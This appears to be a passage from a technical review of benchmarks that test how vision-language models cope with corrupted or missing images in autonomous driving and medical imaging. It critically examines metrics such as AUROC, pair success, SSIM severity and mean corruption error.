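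The AUROC figures are based on ranking answers by VAUQ, a score that combines the model's uncertainty over its next words with an estimate of how much the important parts of the image contributed. A drop in AUROC could therefore mean that VAUQ works less well on damaged images, even if the model's ordinary confidence is still as informative. AUROC also doesn't always fall on damaged images. With lens occlusion, Alpamayo's accuracy dropped from 50.0% to 43.6% while its AUROC rose from 51.7 to 60.5.

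### More corruptions, and a competition

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB)*, tested VLMs on disorderly roads and with degraded camera images. Each driving scene combines six camera views with data on the vehicle's own state, and the 20 perturbations cover light, weather, sensor faults and occlusion. Seven open VLMs answered multiple-choice questions, and an LLM judge graded their written explanations. Mammen and colleagues cite USB for the finding that VLMs still give plausible answers when the image is degraded.

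USB weights its multiple-choice questions by experts' rankings of importance, so planning counts most. This makes sense for safety, but planning scores fell least on DriveBench's black frames, so USB's total may barely change when the images no longer show the road. USB's fixed options may, however, make it harder to score well on planning without usable images than DriveBench's open questions did.

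Competitions show how much teams can gain when they know to expect corrupted images. In *The RoboSense Challenge*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026) report on a 2025 contest whose language track built on DriveBench. Teams answered perception, prediction and planning questions about multi-camera scenes, some of them corrupted. The first phase ran from June to August and counted for 20% of the final score, while the second ran until September on hidden test sets and counted for 80%. The second phase also had a separate corruption score, which seems to measure whether a model can identify the corruption.

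The winning team, TQL, scored 61.0 overall, against 43.5 for the organizers' baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TQL trained InternVL3-8B partly on corruption questions and combined the votes of several models. In the second phase it scored 100% on corruption questions, against the baseline's 81.7%. But it scored only 53.1% on multiple-choice perception questions, against the baseline's 78.6%, so recognizing a corruption such as fog evidently did not guarantee that it could identify what was in the scene. TQL did beat the baseline on the open questions, which an LLM judge graded.

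The fourth-placed team, CVML, put object categories, object positions and map data from the nuScenes annotations into the prompt. Image corruption does not affect those annotations, so the team's result is weak evidence of how well a car would perform if it had to detect the objects from the same corrupted images.

Kong and colleagues conclude that robustness to corruption most distinguished the winning teams. Their results table can't confirm this because it doesn't give clean and corrupted scores for the same questions. A team could have ranked higher by giving better answers in general, even if corruption lowered its score as much as it lowered other teams' scores.

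### Weather that cameras actually recorded

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) tests models on AWDB, a set of 509 dashcam-style clips. The clips fall into four groups, with or without snow and with or without a hazardous event. People wrote the reference descriptions. Open and closed models detected winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy, but accidents with only 51% to 79% accuracy. Showing the models five frames a second instead of one generally helped, especially with open models.

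AWDB shows that a model can name the conditions almost perfectly and still miss an accident. Snow may not explain the low accident scores, because accidents may be just as hard to recognize in clear clips.

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed test of real weather and the newest frontier models. It draws on K-Radar, a set of recordings made in normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. The models receive the camera image along with lidar (laser) and radar measurements shown as pictures from above. The more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions cover three topics. The first is whether a given sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all, and whether the sensors agree. The second is where things are, and the third is risk and safe driving.

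OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 41.9% on the first group, 61.0% on the second and 66.8% on the third. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, from February 2026, scored 54.7%, 88.0% and 80.2%. Both models scored much higher at choosing a cautious action when visibility was poor (92.2% and 99.8%) than at identifying the risky object or area (53.3% and 68.3%). Yan and colleagues interpret this as models recognising that they should be careful but not what the danger is. The high scores may not show even that the models recognise a need for care. If the cautious option is nearly always right, a model can score close to 100% by always picking it, much as LLaVA-1.5 did with "going ahead" in DriveBench. Even the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 94.7% at choosing a cautious action.

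Gemini's lead also calls for some caution because Gemini-3.1-Pro helped make the test. Two open models, InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B, drafted the sensor labels and questions, Gemini refined them, and human annotators checked the questions. However, the two open models gained no obvious advantage from helping, since both scored about 41% on the first group.

Yan and colleagues say that most models do best in normal weather. For the question of how well each sensor can observe an object, the scores are more mixed:

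| Model | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 53.6 | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 56.2 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 34.8 |

GPT-5 scored 14 points higher in sleet than in normal weather, and Gemini did best in fog. It's unlikely that sleet improved GPT-5's view. The right answers change with the weather, so a model that tends to say "partly observable" will do better wherever that happens to be true more often. (The same table gives Perception-R1, another open model, exactly the same five weather scores as Alpamayo-1.5. They are far too low to fit Perception-R1's scores by sensor, so this is probably a copying error.)

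### What artificial weather leaves out

A major advantage of artificial fog is that the clean and foggy frames show the same street, so any change in the score comes from the fog or from chance. Real weather also changes the scene. Snow covers lane markings, people drive more slowly, and there may be fewer pedestrians to count.

Collections of real images can also include difficulties other than poor visibility. *AD2-Bench* (2025) contains 10,000 real road images and 70,000 question-answer pairs. A later paper on the benchmark, *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026), lists seven conditions, from fog and sandstorms to dawn and overcast skies. The dawn scenes were chosen more for their crowded, complicated layouts than for poor visibility, so a low score on them could have little to do with the light.

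Yan and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they also ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DriveBench's artificial weather. The model's perception accuracy was 42.8% on clean frames, 41.5% in fog, 40.1% in rain and 36.2% in the dark. Artificial fog lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 points, while on the real recordings its score was lowest in fog, almost seven points below normal. The questions and scenes differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the fog being real. But we would expect such a gap if the artificial fog doesn't obscure distant objects enough.

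Researchers can also use real conditions to test whether other sensors help, since lidar has its own problems in rain. On real scenes from another dataset, adding a lidar image raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% at night and from 55.9% to 62.9% in rain. The same addition did not improve the accuracy of DriveLMM-o1, a driving model trained only on camera images.

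## Missing camera views and lost frames

Fog affects every camera on a car, but a loose cable can black out one camera and leave the other five working. A driving VLM then has no image of part of the road, and whether it can still answer a question depends on what that image would have shown.

### How several cameras reach the model

DriveBench gives a model up to six separate images in a fixed order: front, front left, front right, back, back left and back right. Their visual tokens follow one another in a single sequence. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead tiles the six views into one video, in two rows of three. A model can also receive earlier frames as extra images or as video.

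When one camera view fails, the model loses a sector of the scene. A neighbouring camera may make up for part of the loss, for example by showing the front half of a lorry whose rear half is in the missing sector. When earlier frames are lost, the model loses information about how the scene changes over time. A single frame can show where a pedestrian is, but not how fast she is walking or that a cyclist has just disappeared behind a van.

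Replacing the lost image with a black one keeps the other five in their usual positions. If the car leaves the image out instead, each later image moves up one place, and a model that relies on the order could mistake a rear view for a side view. Labelling each image with its camera should prevent this mistake.

### Camera Crash and Frame Lost

Two of DriveBench's 15 corruptions imitate these failures. Camera Crash replaces the images from particular cameras with black ones, as if those cameras had stopped working. Frame Lost turns randomly chosen images black, as a brief transmission fault might. DriveBench mostly tests models on images from a single moment, so both corruptions amount to blacking out some of those images.

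The table gives accuracy on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions, from the supplement by Xie and colleagues. The clear and black columns are for comparison.

| Model | All clear | Camera Crash | Frame Lost | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 34.5 |
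| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 23.0 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 32.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 39.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |

The table leaves out both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, whose scores never changed, and Dolphins, which never reached 10%. For the last six models in the table, Frame Lost lowered scores more than any of the other 14 corruptions. It lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score by 30.5 points, while no kind of weather, blur or compression lowered it by more than five.

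These scores are weak evidence of how well a model copes when one of six cameras fails. When a question concerns only one camera, Xie and colleagues send only that camera's image. So a question about a vehicle in the back view comes with either a good picture of it or a black rectangle, and the model has no other view to use. People also did badly under Frame Lost, with six right answers out of 15, compared with 14 out of 15 on clear images.

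If each question comes with one image, either clear or black, a model's score under Camera Crash or Frame Lost should be a weighted average of its scores on clear images and on black ones. Qwen2-VL-72B's results would then mean that about 58% of the relevant images were black under Camera Crash and 84% under Frame Lost, and Phi-3's results give 59% and 84%. But InternVL2's Camera Crash score implies only 18%, and GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT scored lower with some images black than with all of them black, which a weighted average can't produce. Noise may explain some of these discrepancies, but the assumption of one image per question evidently doesn't explain all the results.

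Questions about the whole scene better test whether the remaining cameras help. On the 61 open prediction questions, such as which object the driver should notice first, Qwen2-VL-72B's judge score fell from 49.4 to 40.9 under Camera Crash and 34.8 under Frame Lost, but to 5.6 when every image was black. DriveLM-Agent's score rose from 44.3 to 46.3 under Camera Crash, then fell to 33.6 under Frame Lost and 4.7 with all-black images. Both models seem to have used the surviving views. Their answers may still be unsafe, because the object to notice first may have been in the view that failed.

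Models can also invent objects when images are missing. In one Frame Lost example from Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o listed objects visible in the remaining images, while LLaVA-NeXT and DriveLM-Agent added objects that none of the images showed.

### Which camera holds the answer

A fairer test of a lost view would sort questions by the camera they depend on. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Answer Come From?*, did this for 122 questions about possible conflicts between road users. For each question, people checked which of six nuScenes cameras gave the most direct evidence. (For five questions, no camera did.)

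The researchers then gave models only the decisive view, which is equivalent to losing the other five cameras. Claude answered 89.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 78.7%. The models can therefore answer many of these questions without five of the cameras, provided that the one with the decisive view still works.

Identifying the decisive camera was harder. With all six views, Claude picked it 82.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 77.5%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked it only 12.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Some models chose the front camera too often.

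Wang and colleagues also asked models to name the relevant camera and answer the question together, and counted a reply only if both were right. Claude scored 73.2%. They conclude that finding the view is a major bottleneck, but the stricter scoring alone would lower Claude's score from 89.3%. Multiplying Claude's separate scores for naming the camera and answering the question gives 74%, and the same calculation comes within three points of the combined score for every other model. If extra views don't change how often a model answers correctly, then models answered about as well after naming the wrong camera as after naming the right one. It would then be unwise to decide whether a failed camera matters by asking a model which camera it relied on.

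*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests camera loss more directly. It uses the same questions but splits the six cameras into two sets of three, without regard to which one is decisive. The model receives one set or both, and with a single set it also gets a notice naming the missing cameras. Since only one set contains the decisive camera, the design can distinguish the effect of losing cameras in general from the effect of losing the decisive one.

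Some questions require several camera views at once, which *CrossView* (2026) confirmed by restricting models to one camera. In one driving example, a model placed an object in front of the car when it was on the car's right, apparently because the model interpreted each view separately.

Liu and colleagues selected driving clips in which, according to a large VLM, the front camera alone was not enough. Even when models received all six views, their planning scores were a poor measure of perception. Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model built for reasoning about the physical world, scored 98.6 on planning, but it and the other specialist models averaged only 28 to 34 on questions about motion. In DriveBench, GPT-4o's planning score rose from 75.8 to 84.1 under Camera Crash. Planning scores are therefore not a reliable way to check whether a driving VLM has detected a dead camera.

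### DriveAnswer: the same question with and without enough evidence

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a benchmark that addresses when a model should stop answering, which none of the tests above covers. It has 20,151 questions about nuScenes scenes, each in two versions. The strong version includes the camera views and moments needed to justify the answer, and the weak version leaves out at least one of them. The images are original nuScenes frames with no blurring or other damage.

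Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and one camera frame shows a hatchback by the kerb 20 metres ahead. The hatchback's position and wheel angle may look the same in that frame whether it is parked or pulling away. Half a second later, the camera has moved forward five metres. If the hatchback is now 15 metres away, it is standing still. If it is 18 metres away, it has moved three metres in half a second, or about 22 km/h.

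In DriveAnswer, the correct answer about the hatchback is "stationary" or "moving" when the model is given both frames, but when it is given only the first, it should abstain, even if the hatchback is parked. The hatchback is equally visible in both versions, so a model can't pass by checking whether it can see the object. In 60% of the weak versions that Nguyen and colleagues audited, every object in the question was still visible.

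The questions fall into seven families:

| Family | Questions | What the weak version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Motion state | 6,676 | Other moments that show whether the object moves |
| Spatial relation | 6,098 | The view that shows where the objects are relative to each other |
| Temporal relation | 2,354 | Moments that show how that relation changes |
| Cross-view recovery | 2,060 | A second camera that identifies the object |
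| Map relation | 1,451 | The view that connects an object to a lane or crossing |
| Decision | 1,132 | The frames before and after the moment in question |
| Temporal recovery | 380 | A nearby moment that identifies the object |

A reviewer checked 120 pairs from the six families other than the decision family. The strong version had enough evidence in 117 pairs, and the weak version had too little in 117.

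Pair success is the share of questions for which a model answers the strong version correctly and abstains on the weak one. A model that always answers or always abstains gets zero. The unsupported commitment rate is the share of weak versions that the model answers anyway. The next table gives results, in percent, for untrained models on 2,830 test questions from the same six families.

| Model | Correct with enough evidence | Pair success | Unsupported commitment |
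|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31 | 44.35 | 30.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81 | 17.42 | 50.74 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44 | 13.71 | 55.94 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64 | 14.13 | 58.98 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47 | 8.62 | 70.64 |

Gemma-4-12B did best, but still answered nearly a third of the weak versions. All five are open models of modest size, so the results may not apply to the largest current ones.

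Qwen3-VL-8B's average combines opposite failures on two types of question. On the 1,109 motion questions, it answered 83.23% of the strong versions correctly, where it had enough evidence, but its pair success was only 1.08% because it also answered 98% of the weak versions instead of abstaining. On cross-view recovery, it abstained on every weak version but also on 48% of the strong ones. Whether it answered seems to have depended mainly on the type of question, and much less on the images.

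Questions in the decision family ask whether the car should proceed, slow or stop. Four of the five models never abstained on the weak versions of these questions, so their pair success was zero. These zeros are harder to call failures, because a driver who can't tell what the traffic is doing should usually slow down, yet DriveAnswer counts "slow" as an unsupported commitment.

### Training models to abstain

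Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,215 matched questions, from different scenes than the test. For each question, the simplest training objective averages two errors:

loss = ½ × [error against the correct answer, strong version + error against "abstain", weak version]

A second recipe also trained the models to draw boxes around the objects mentioned in the question. A third added a penalty unless the model favoured the answer more, and abstention less, when the evidence was present than when it was missing.

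The simplest recipe produced nearly all the improvement in pair success, raising it to 81.20% for Gemma and 82.86% for Qwen. Unsupported commitment fell to 0.42% and 1.70%. With the third recipe, pair success was 82.44% and 82.08%, so the additions barely changed when the models answered. Box training did improve localization, raising the share of questions for which Gemma located every required object from 49.58% to 73.00%.

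The gains from the simplest recipe varied between families. The table gives pair success in percent, before and after training.

| Family (test questions) | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Motion state (1,109) | 33.9 → 84.8 | 1.1 → 89.1 |
| Spatial relation (868) | 51.3 → 92.6 | 27.2 → 90.9 |
| Temporal relation (438) | 46.4 → 52.7 | 15.8 → 53.2 |
| Cross-view recovery (201) | 53.7 → 100 | 51.7 → 100 |
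| Map relation (185) | 51.9 → 50.3 | 26.0 → 56.8 |
| Temporal recovery (29) | 93.1 → 100 | 82.8 → 100 |

### Judging the evidence or counting the images

The models may have learned to check whether the images contain what the question needs. But they may also have learned a much simpler rule, which is to abstain whenever they receive fewer images or time labels than usual. They could learn this rule from motion questions, because the weak version of each question keeps one moment and removes the others that would show movement.

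To check for shortcuts, Nguyen and colleagues removed the images from Gemma's input but kept the question, the answer options, and the camera and time labels. Gemma then abstained almost every time and passed only 3.08% of pairs, so an untrained Gemma can't pass the test from the text alone. The trained models could still be using a shortcut, because they had seen thousands of examples linking particular inputs to abstention. Ruling this out would require running the same control on them.

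Several of the trained models' results look like what the shortcut rule would produce. After the simplest training, both models abstained on every weak version in the motion, temporal-relation and two recovery families. Those families make up 1,777 of the 2,830 test questions, and their weak versions all lack some moments or a camera. The models were much worse at answering the questions. On temporal relations, they answered only about 53% of the strong versions correctly.

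The cross-view recovery result is the most suspicious. Trained Qwen passed all 201 pairs, but when asked separately to locate the required objects, it found all of them for only 1% of the questions. These questions also seem to have only one right answer apart from abstaining, since even before training, every answer that any of the five models gave to a strong version was correct. A model could therefore pass by saying "yes" when there is a second camera and abstaining when there isn't.

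A similar rule for decisions, answering "slow" on every strong version and abstaining on every weak one, would have 77.0% pair success, because "slow" is the reference answer for 77.0% of the strong versions. Qwen reached at most 76.4% in a separate training run that included this family.

The results on spatial relations are better evidence that the models learned something about the images. In the printed example, the weak version doesn't show the minivan in question, so a model could abstain because it can't find the minivan. Pair success above 90% suggests that the models learned at least this much, although noticing a missing object is easier than judging whether a sequence shows movement. The simple rule may also fail on some motion questions, since the captions describe some weak versions as sequences.

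A tester could separate the two explanations by keeping the number of images constant, replacing the removed frames with copies of the remaining one and giving each copy a normal time label. The model should still abstain if its abstention depends on the evidence in the images, but answer if it depends only on how many there are. Cars can produce the same kind of input when a camera freezes and keeps sending its last picture.

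## Acquisition artifacts in radiology and eye scans

MRI and CT scanners calculate their pictures from many separate measurements, each of which affects the whole image. A patient who moves for a second can therefore leave marks all over the scan, whereas dirt on the lens of a driving camera, which records its picture directly, spoils only one part of the frame. Some of the marks on a scan look like anatomy or disease. Radiologists call such distortions artifacts, a term that also covers faults that arise when someone prepares or digitizes a medical image.

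### What goes wrong in the scanner

An MRI scanner measures the strength of the striped patterns, from broad to fine, that add up to an image, and software turns these measurements into a picture with a Fourier transform. The measurements can take minutes. If the patient moves partway through, the later measurements are of a body in a different position, so the picture is blurred and contains ghosts, which are faint, displaced copies of bright edges. If the movement is regular, as in breathing, the ghosts are evenly spaced. To simulate motion, a program shifts or rotates copies of a clean image, converts each copy into the same kind of measurements, mixes measurements from different copies, and turns the mixture back into a picture.

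MRI pictures can also be brighter on one side than the other, because the coils that pick up the signal are more sensitive to nearby tissue. Simulations of this bias field multiply the clean image by a smooth pattern:

- observed brightness at (x, y) = true brightness at (x, y) × exp(P(x, y))

P is a random polynomial that changes slowly across the image. If P is 0.3 at one edge and −0.3 at the other, the same tissue looks 1.8 times as bright at the first edge as at the second. A model that associates brightness with tumours could then detect a tumour in healthy tissue.

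Noise adds a different random amount to each pixel:

- observed brightness = true brightness + σ × z

The value z is drawn from a bell curve separately for each pixel, and σ sets the strength of the noise. In X-ray and CT images, much of the grain comes from the random arrival of photons. If a detector receives N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N, which is 1% of the count for 10,000 photons and 2% for 2,500. Cutting the radiation dose to a quarter therefore doubles the relative noise.

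A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and calculates how much each point absorbs. A metal implant blocks nearly all the X-rays that hit it, so the scanner gets almost no data along those lines, and the calculation turns the gaps into bright and dark streaks. Beam hardening happens because an X-ray beam contains photons of different energies and the body absorbs the lower-energy ones more readily. The remaining photons get through more easily than the calculation assumes, so the middle of a thick body part looks less dense than it is, an effect called cupping. *Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds two faults that come from reducing radiation or scan time. Low-dose scans are grainy, and scans taken from too few angles (sparse view) have regular stripes.

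An ordinary X-ray takes only a moment, so movement blurs the image instead of producing ghosts. Some photons scatter off tissue and land in the wrong place on the detector, adding a haze that can hide faint shadows in the lungs. A grid of lead strips blocks much of this scatter but may leave its own lines on the image. Too little exposure makes the image grainy, and too much can saturate the detector.

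Ultrasound builds an image from echoes. Bone and gallstones reflect or absorb nearly all the sound, which leaves a dark shadow behind them, and sound that bounces repeatedly between two surfaces adds false, evenly spaced lines. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) similarly uses reflected light to show the layers of the retina. It scans column by column, so neighbouring columns no longer line up when the eye drifts or makes a tiny involuntary jump, and a blink leaves a gap in the image.

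The tests below simulate artifacts on finished images, because the question sets don't include the scanner's raw measurements. This matters most for CT, because a stored CT image usually shows only part of the range of densities the scanner measured. A program can therefore add plausible streaks, but it can't calculate exactly how a metal hip would have changed that patient's scan.

### How strong is a strong artifact?

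Cui and colleagues, whose MedFM-Robust benchmark appeared in May 2026, set the strength of each artifact by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small windows of the clean and damaged images and averages the results:

- SSIM = [(2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2s₁₂ + c₂)] ÷ [(m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(s₁² + s₂² + c₂)]

In each window, m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two images, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and s₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when both images are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The program uses binary search to find the setting for each artifact at each level, though some artifacts never reach level 5.

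SSIM compares artifacts by how much they change the picture, which can differ from how much they hide from a doctor. If an artifact erases a tumour that covers 2% of the image and changes nothing else, SSIM stays at about 0.98, which counts as the mildest level. Shifting the whole image sideways can lower SSIM far more without hiding anything. The benchmark's perturbations include rotation, scaling and shifting, so some of its "severe" images may be fully readable.

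A more direct method is to ask radiologists. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists each artifact at increasing strength. The radiologists marked the highest strength that left the diagnostic features intact (level 1) and the strength at which diagnosis became difficult but still possible (level 2).

### Mild artifacts in brain, retina and chest images

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, asked models whether an image was normal or showed disease. They used 200 images of each of three kinds, half of them normal: brain MRI scans with or without tumours, OCT scans with or without macular disease, and chest X-rays with or without pneumonia or COVID-19. They then added five artifacts, namely noise, motion, a bias field, cropping and rotation. The weak versions were meant to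 leave the image interpretable. (Strong versions tested whether models notice an unreadable image.)

The models were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 11B, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. Like CLIP, BiomedCLIP turns the image and the text of each possible answer into vectors and picks the answer whose vector is closest to the image's, so it can't decline to answer. It isn't a VLM in the usual sense because it doesn't write answers.

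The published changes in accuracy are relative. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming those two cover the same models.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Relative change | Points lost | Share of the lead over 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.34% | 2.2 | 15% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.06% | 5.5 | 53% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.46% | 6.3 | 61% |

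Since half the images are normal, always giving the same answer would score 50%. On clean X-rays, the average model beat that by only 10.4 points, and weak artifacts removed more than half of that margin. The comparison slightly penalizes models that refuse, because Cheng and colleagues counted refusals and remarks about poor image quality as wrong answers.

Weak noise reduced BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 0.760 to 0.466. The reported 95% interval extends about four points on each side of the lower score, but it would extend about seven if the errors were spread evenly over normal and diseased images. BiomedCLIP was therefore probably putting most of the noisy X-rays into one class.

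Weak noise may have this effect on chest X-rays in particular because pneumonia shows up as pale patches in lungs that should be dark, so anything that makes the lungs paler could look like disease. The Claude models' results fit this explanation. With weak artifacts, they found more of the diseased X-rays but were less accurate overall, which means they also raised more false alarms. On MRI and OCT images, models tended to miss more disease instead.

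The artifacts are also less realistic on some images than on others. Cheng and colleagues used TorchIO software to add the same five artifacts to all three kinds of image. A bias field comes from MRI coils, so on a chest X-ray it can only approximate uneven exposure. TorchIO's standard motion routine imitates movement during an MRI scan, and if the team used it on X-rays, it would have added ghosting that real X-rays don't have.

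### When damage improves the score

Some artifacts raised accuracy on brain scans. Cropping raised the accuracy of the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.739, a relative gain of 13.3%, or about 17 more correct answers out of 200. Cheng and colleagues suggest that cropping removed empty black background and left the tumour larger in the frame, which would make it more a useful preprocessing step than a fault. This explanation is plausible because brain tumours in these scans are often large and central.

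A bias field raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same scans by 8.9%, again in relative terms. Uneven brightness should not make tumours easier to see. The score probably rose because GPT-4o refused fewer questions when the image had an artifact. Its safety training makes it less likely to give a diagnosis, and each refusal lowers its score. The paper reports both gains as highly significant, but it seems to have run its t-tests on 1,000 resamplings of the same answers, which makes almost any difference look statistically significant.

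BiomedCLIP's result on noisy brain scans is the most worrying of the apparent improvements. Its accuracy rose from 0.770 to 0.801, but its sensitivity, the share of tumours it found, fell from 0.950 to 0.782. With 100 tumour scans and 100 normal ones, that means it missed about 22 tumours instead of 5 and raised about 18 false alarms instead of 41. Despite the higher accuracy, the model would be worse for screening patients because it missed more tumours.

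Other models' accuracy barely changed because it was low to begin with. Llama 3.2 labeled most images diseased and MedGemma labeled most normal, so both scored close to 50% on many tests. When prompted to reason step by step about clean chest X-rays, MedGemma gave a conclusion that contradicted its own reasoning in 20.4% of cases, and weak motion artifacts raised this to 42.7%. An accuracy score near 50% could easily hide this increase.

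MedGemma did much worse with real artifacts. Cheng and colleagues also tested how well models detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs taken in Chinese hospitals. MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower on poor but readable photographs than on good ones, and its specificity, the share of normal images it called normal, was 77.5% lower. The good and poor photographs show different patients, so image quality may not explain the whole gap. MedGemma was also the best of the models at flagging ungradable photographs. If it also flagged some of the poor but readable ones, the scoring counted those flags as errors.

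### MedFM-Robust: answering questions and drawing boxes

Cui and colleagues built a benchmark with 40 perturbations. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur and compression, and 28 imitate artifacts specific to certain kinds of image, such as metal streaks in CT or blinks in OCT. They applied each of the 28 only to the matching kind of image. They tested five VLMs on 500 questions from OmniMedVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about medical images.

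Gemini-2.5-flash had the best clean score, 67.0%, and the largest drop, 36.1 points. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points. MedGemma lost only 3.1 points, and Cui and colleagues call it the most consistently robust of the medical VLMs.

How much accuracy a model can lose depends on how far above guessing it starts. OmniMedVQA questions typically have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Gemini scored 42 points above that on clean images and about 6 points above it on damaged ones, losing 86% of its lead over guessing. GPT-4o-mini lost about a quarter of its lead. The paper says that the general-purpose models scored higher on these questions than the medical ones, which would put MedGemma's clean score below 50%. Its 3.1-point drop would then be at least 12% of its lead, or nearly a third if it started at 35%. MedGemma may well be steadier than Gemini, but the 3.1-point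 drop alone doesn't show it. Gemini's 30.9% on damaged images may not be far below what some of the stable models scored on clean ones.

Gemini's 36.1-point loss is also hard to reconcile with the paper's results for individual perturbations. Motion blur and Gaussian blur hurt question answering most, lowering accuracy by around 8 points. But Gemini's loss and the smaller losses of the other four models average more than 10 points across all perturbations. That average can't exceed the loss from the worst perturbations, so the two figures must cover different models or different severities. Gemini may also have stopped giving answers in the expected format when images were damaged, which would lower its score just as misreading them would. This one result is not enough to conclude that the best model at reading medical images is also the most fragile.

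In the localization test, a model draws a box around a structure. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. A box of exactly the right size therefore fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width.

General-purpose models scored between 0% and 10% without training for this task, so there was little to measure. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the medical models by a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged:

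| Model | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5 | 69.2% | 29.0% |

The model that lost 3.1 points on multiple-choice questions lost 43.1 when it had to show where something was. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning. That may be part of the cause, since LoRA also gave the least robust results in their separate tests of networks that outline organs and lesions. But the tasks also differ in how much guessing helps. Random guessing scores about 25% on the multiple-choice questions, while a random box is almost never counted as correct, so nearly the whole localization score depends on the image. A model may also still recognize a liver in a blurred image but no longer be able to find its edge.

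Some of the loss could also come from the scoring. Rotating or shifting an image moves the structure, and unless the reference box moves with it, a correct answer counts as wrong. This can't be the main explanation, because compression and Gaussian noise caused the largest losses, at 32.9 and 32.6 points, and neither moves the structure.

### CLIP-type models with little to lose

In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) introduce MediMeta-C, which tests models like BiomedCLIP on blood cell images, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and OCT scans. They apply seven general corruptions (two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation) at five severities, but not scanner faults such as metal streaks. They conclude that existing medical models degrade severely on corrupted images.

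The main measure is mean corruption error. For each corruption, it divides the sum of a model's error rates over the five severities by the same sum for the original CLIP. The score is the average of these ratios across corruptions, as a percentage, so CLIP scores 100 by definition. It measures how many errors a model makes compared with CLIP, not how much the corruption harmed the model. On retinal photographs, BiomedCLIP scores 372.3 even though its accuracy barely changed, from 20.94% on clean images to 21.04% on corrupted ones.

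The accuracies in the paper's appendix, clean and then averaged over all corruptions, tell a different story from the headline:

| Model | Chest X-ray (3 classes) | Retinal photograph (2 classes) | Retinal OCT (4 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.5 → 37.0 | 78.3 → 78.8 | 24.3 → 24.9 |
| MedCLIP | 41.0 → 38.7 | 54.1 → 51.9 | 36.7 → 29.3 |
| BiomedCLIP | 37.5 → 38.0 | 20.9 → 21.0 | 20.7 → 22.1 |
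| UniMedCLIP | 37.5 → 38.6 | 78.9 → 78.7 | 24.7 → 25.0 |

Three models score exactly 37.50% on clean chest X-rays, or 234 of the 624 images. The simplest explanation is that all three put every image in the same class. Constant predictions could also explain CLIP's apparent accuracy and near-perfect robustness on retinal photographs, where it scores 78–79%. BiomedCLIP's 20.94% and the 79.06% that CLIP-type models reach under some corruptions add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model labeled every image "normal" and the others labeled every image "abnormal". LLaVA-1.5 showed the same false robustness in DriveBench.

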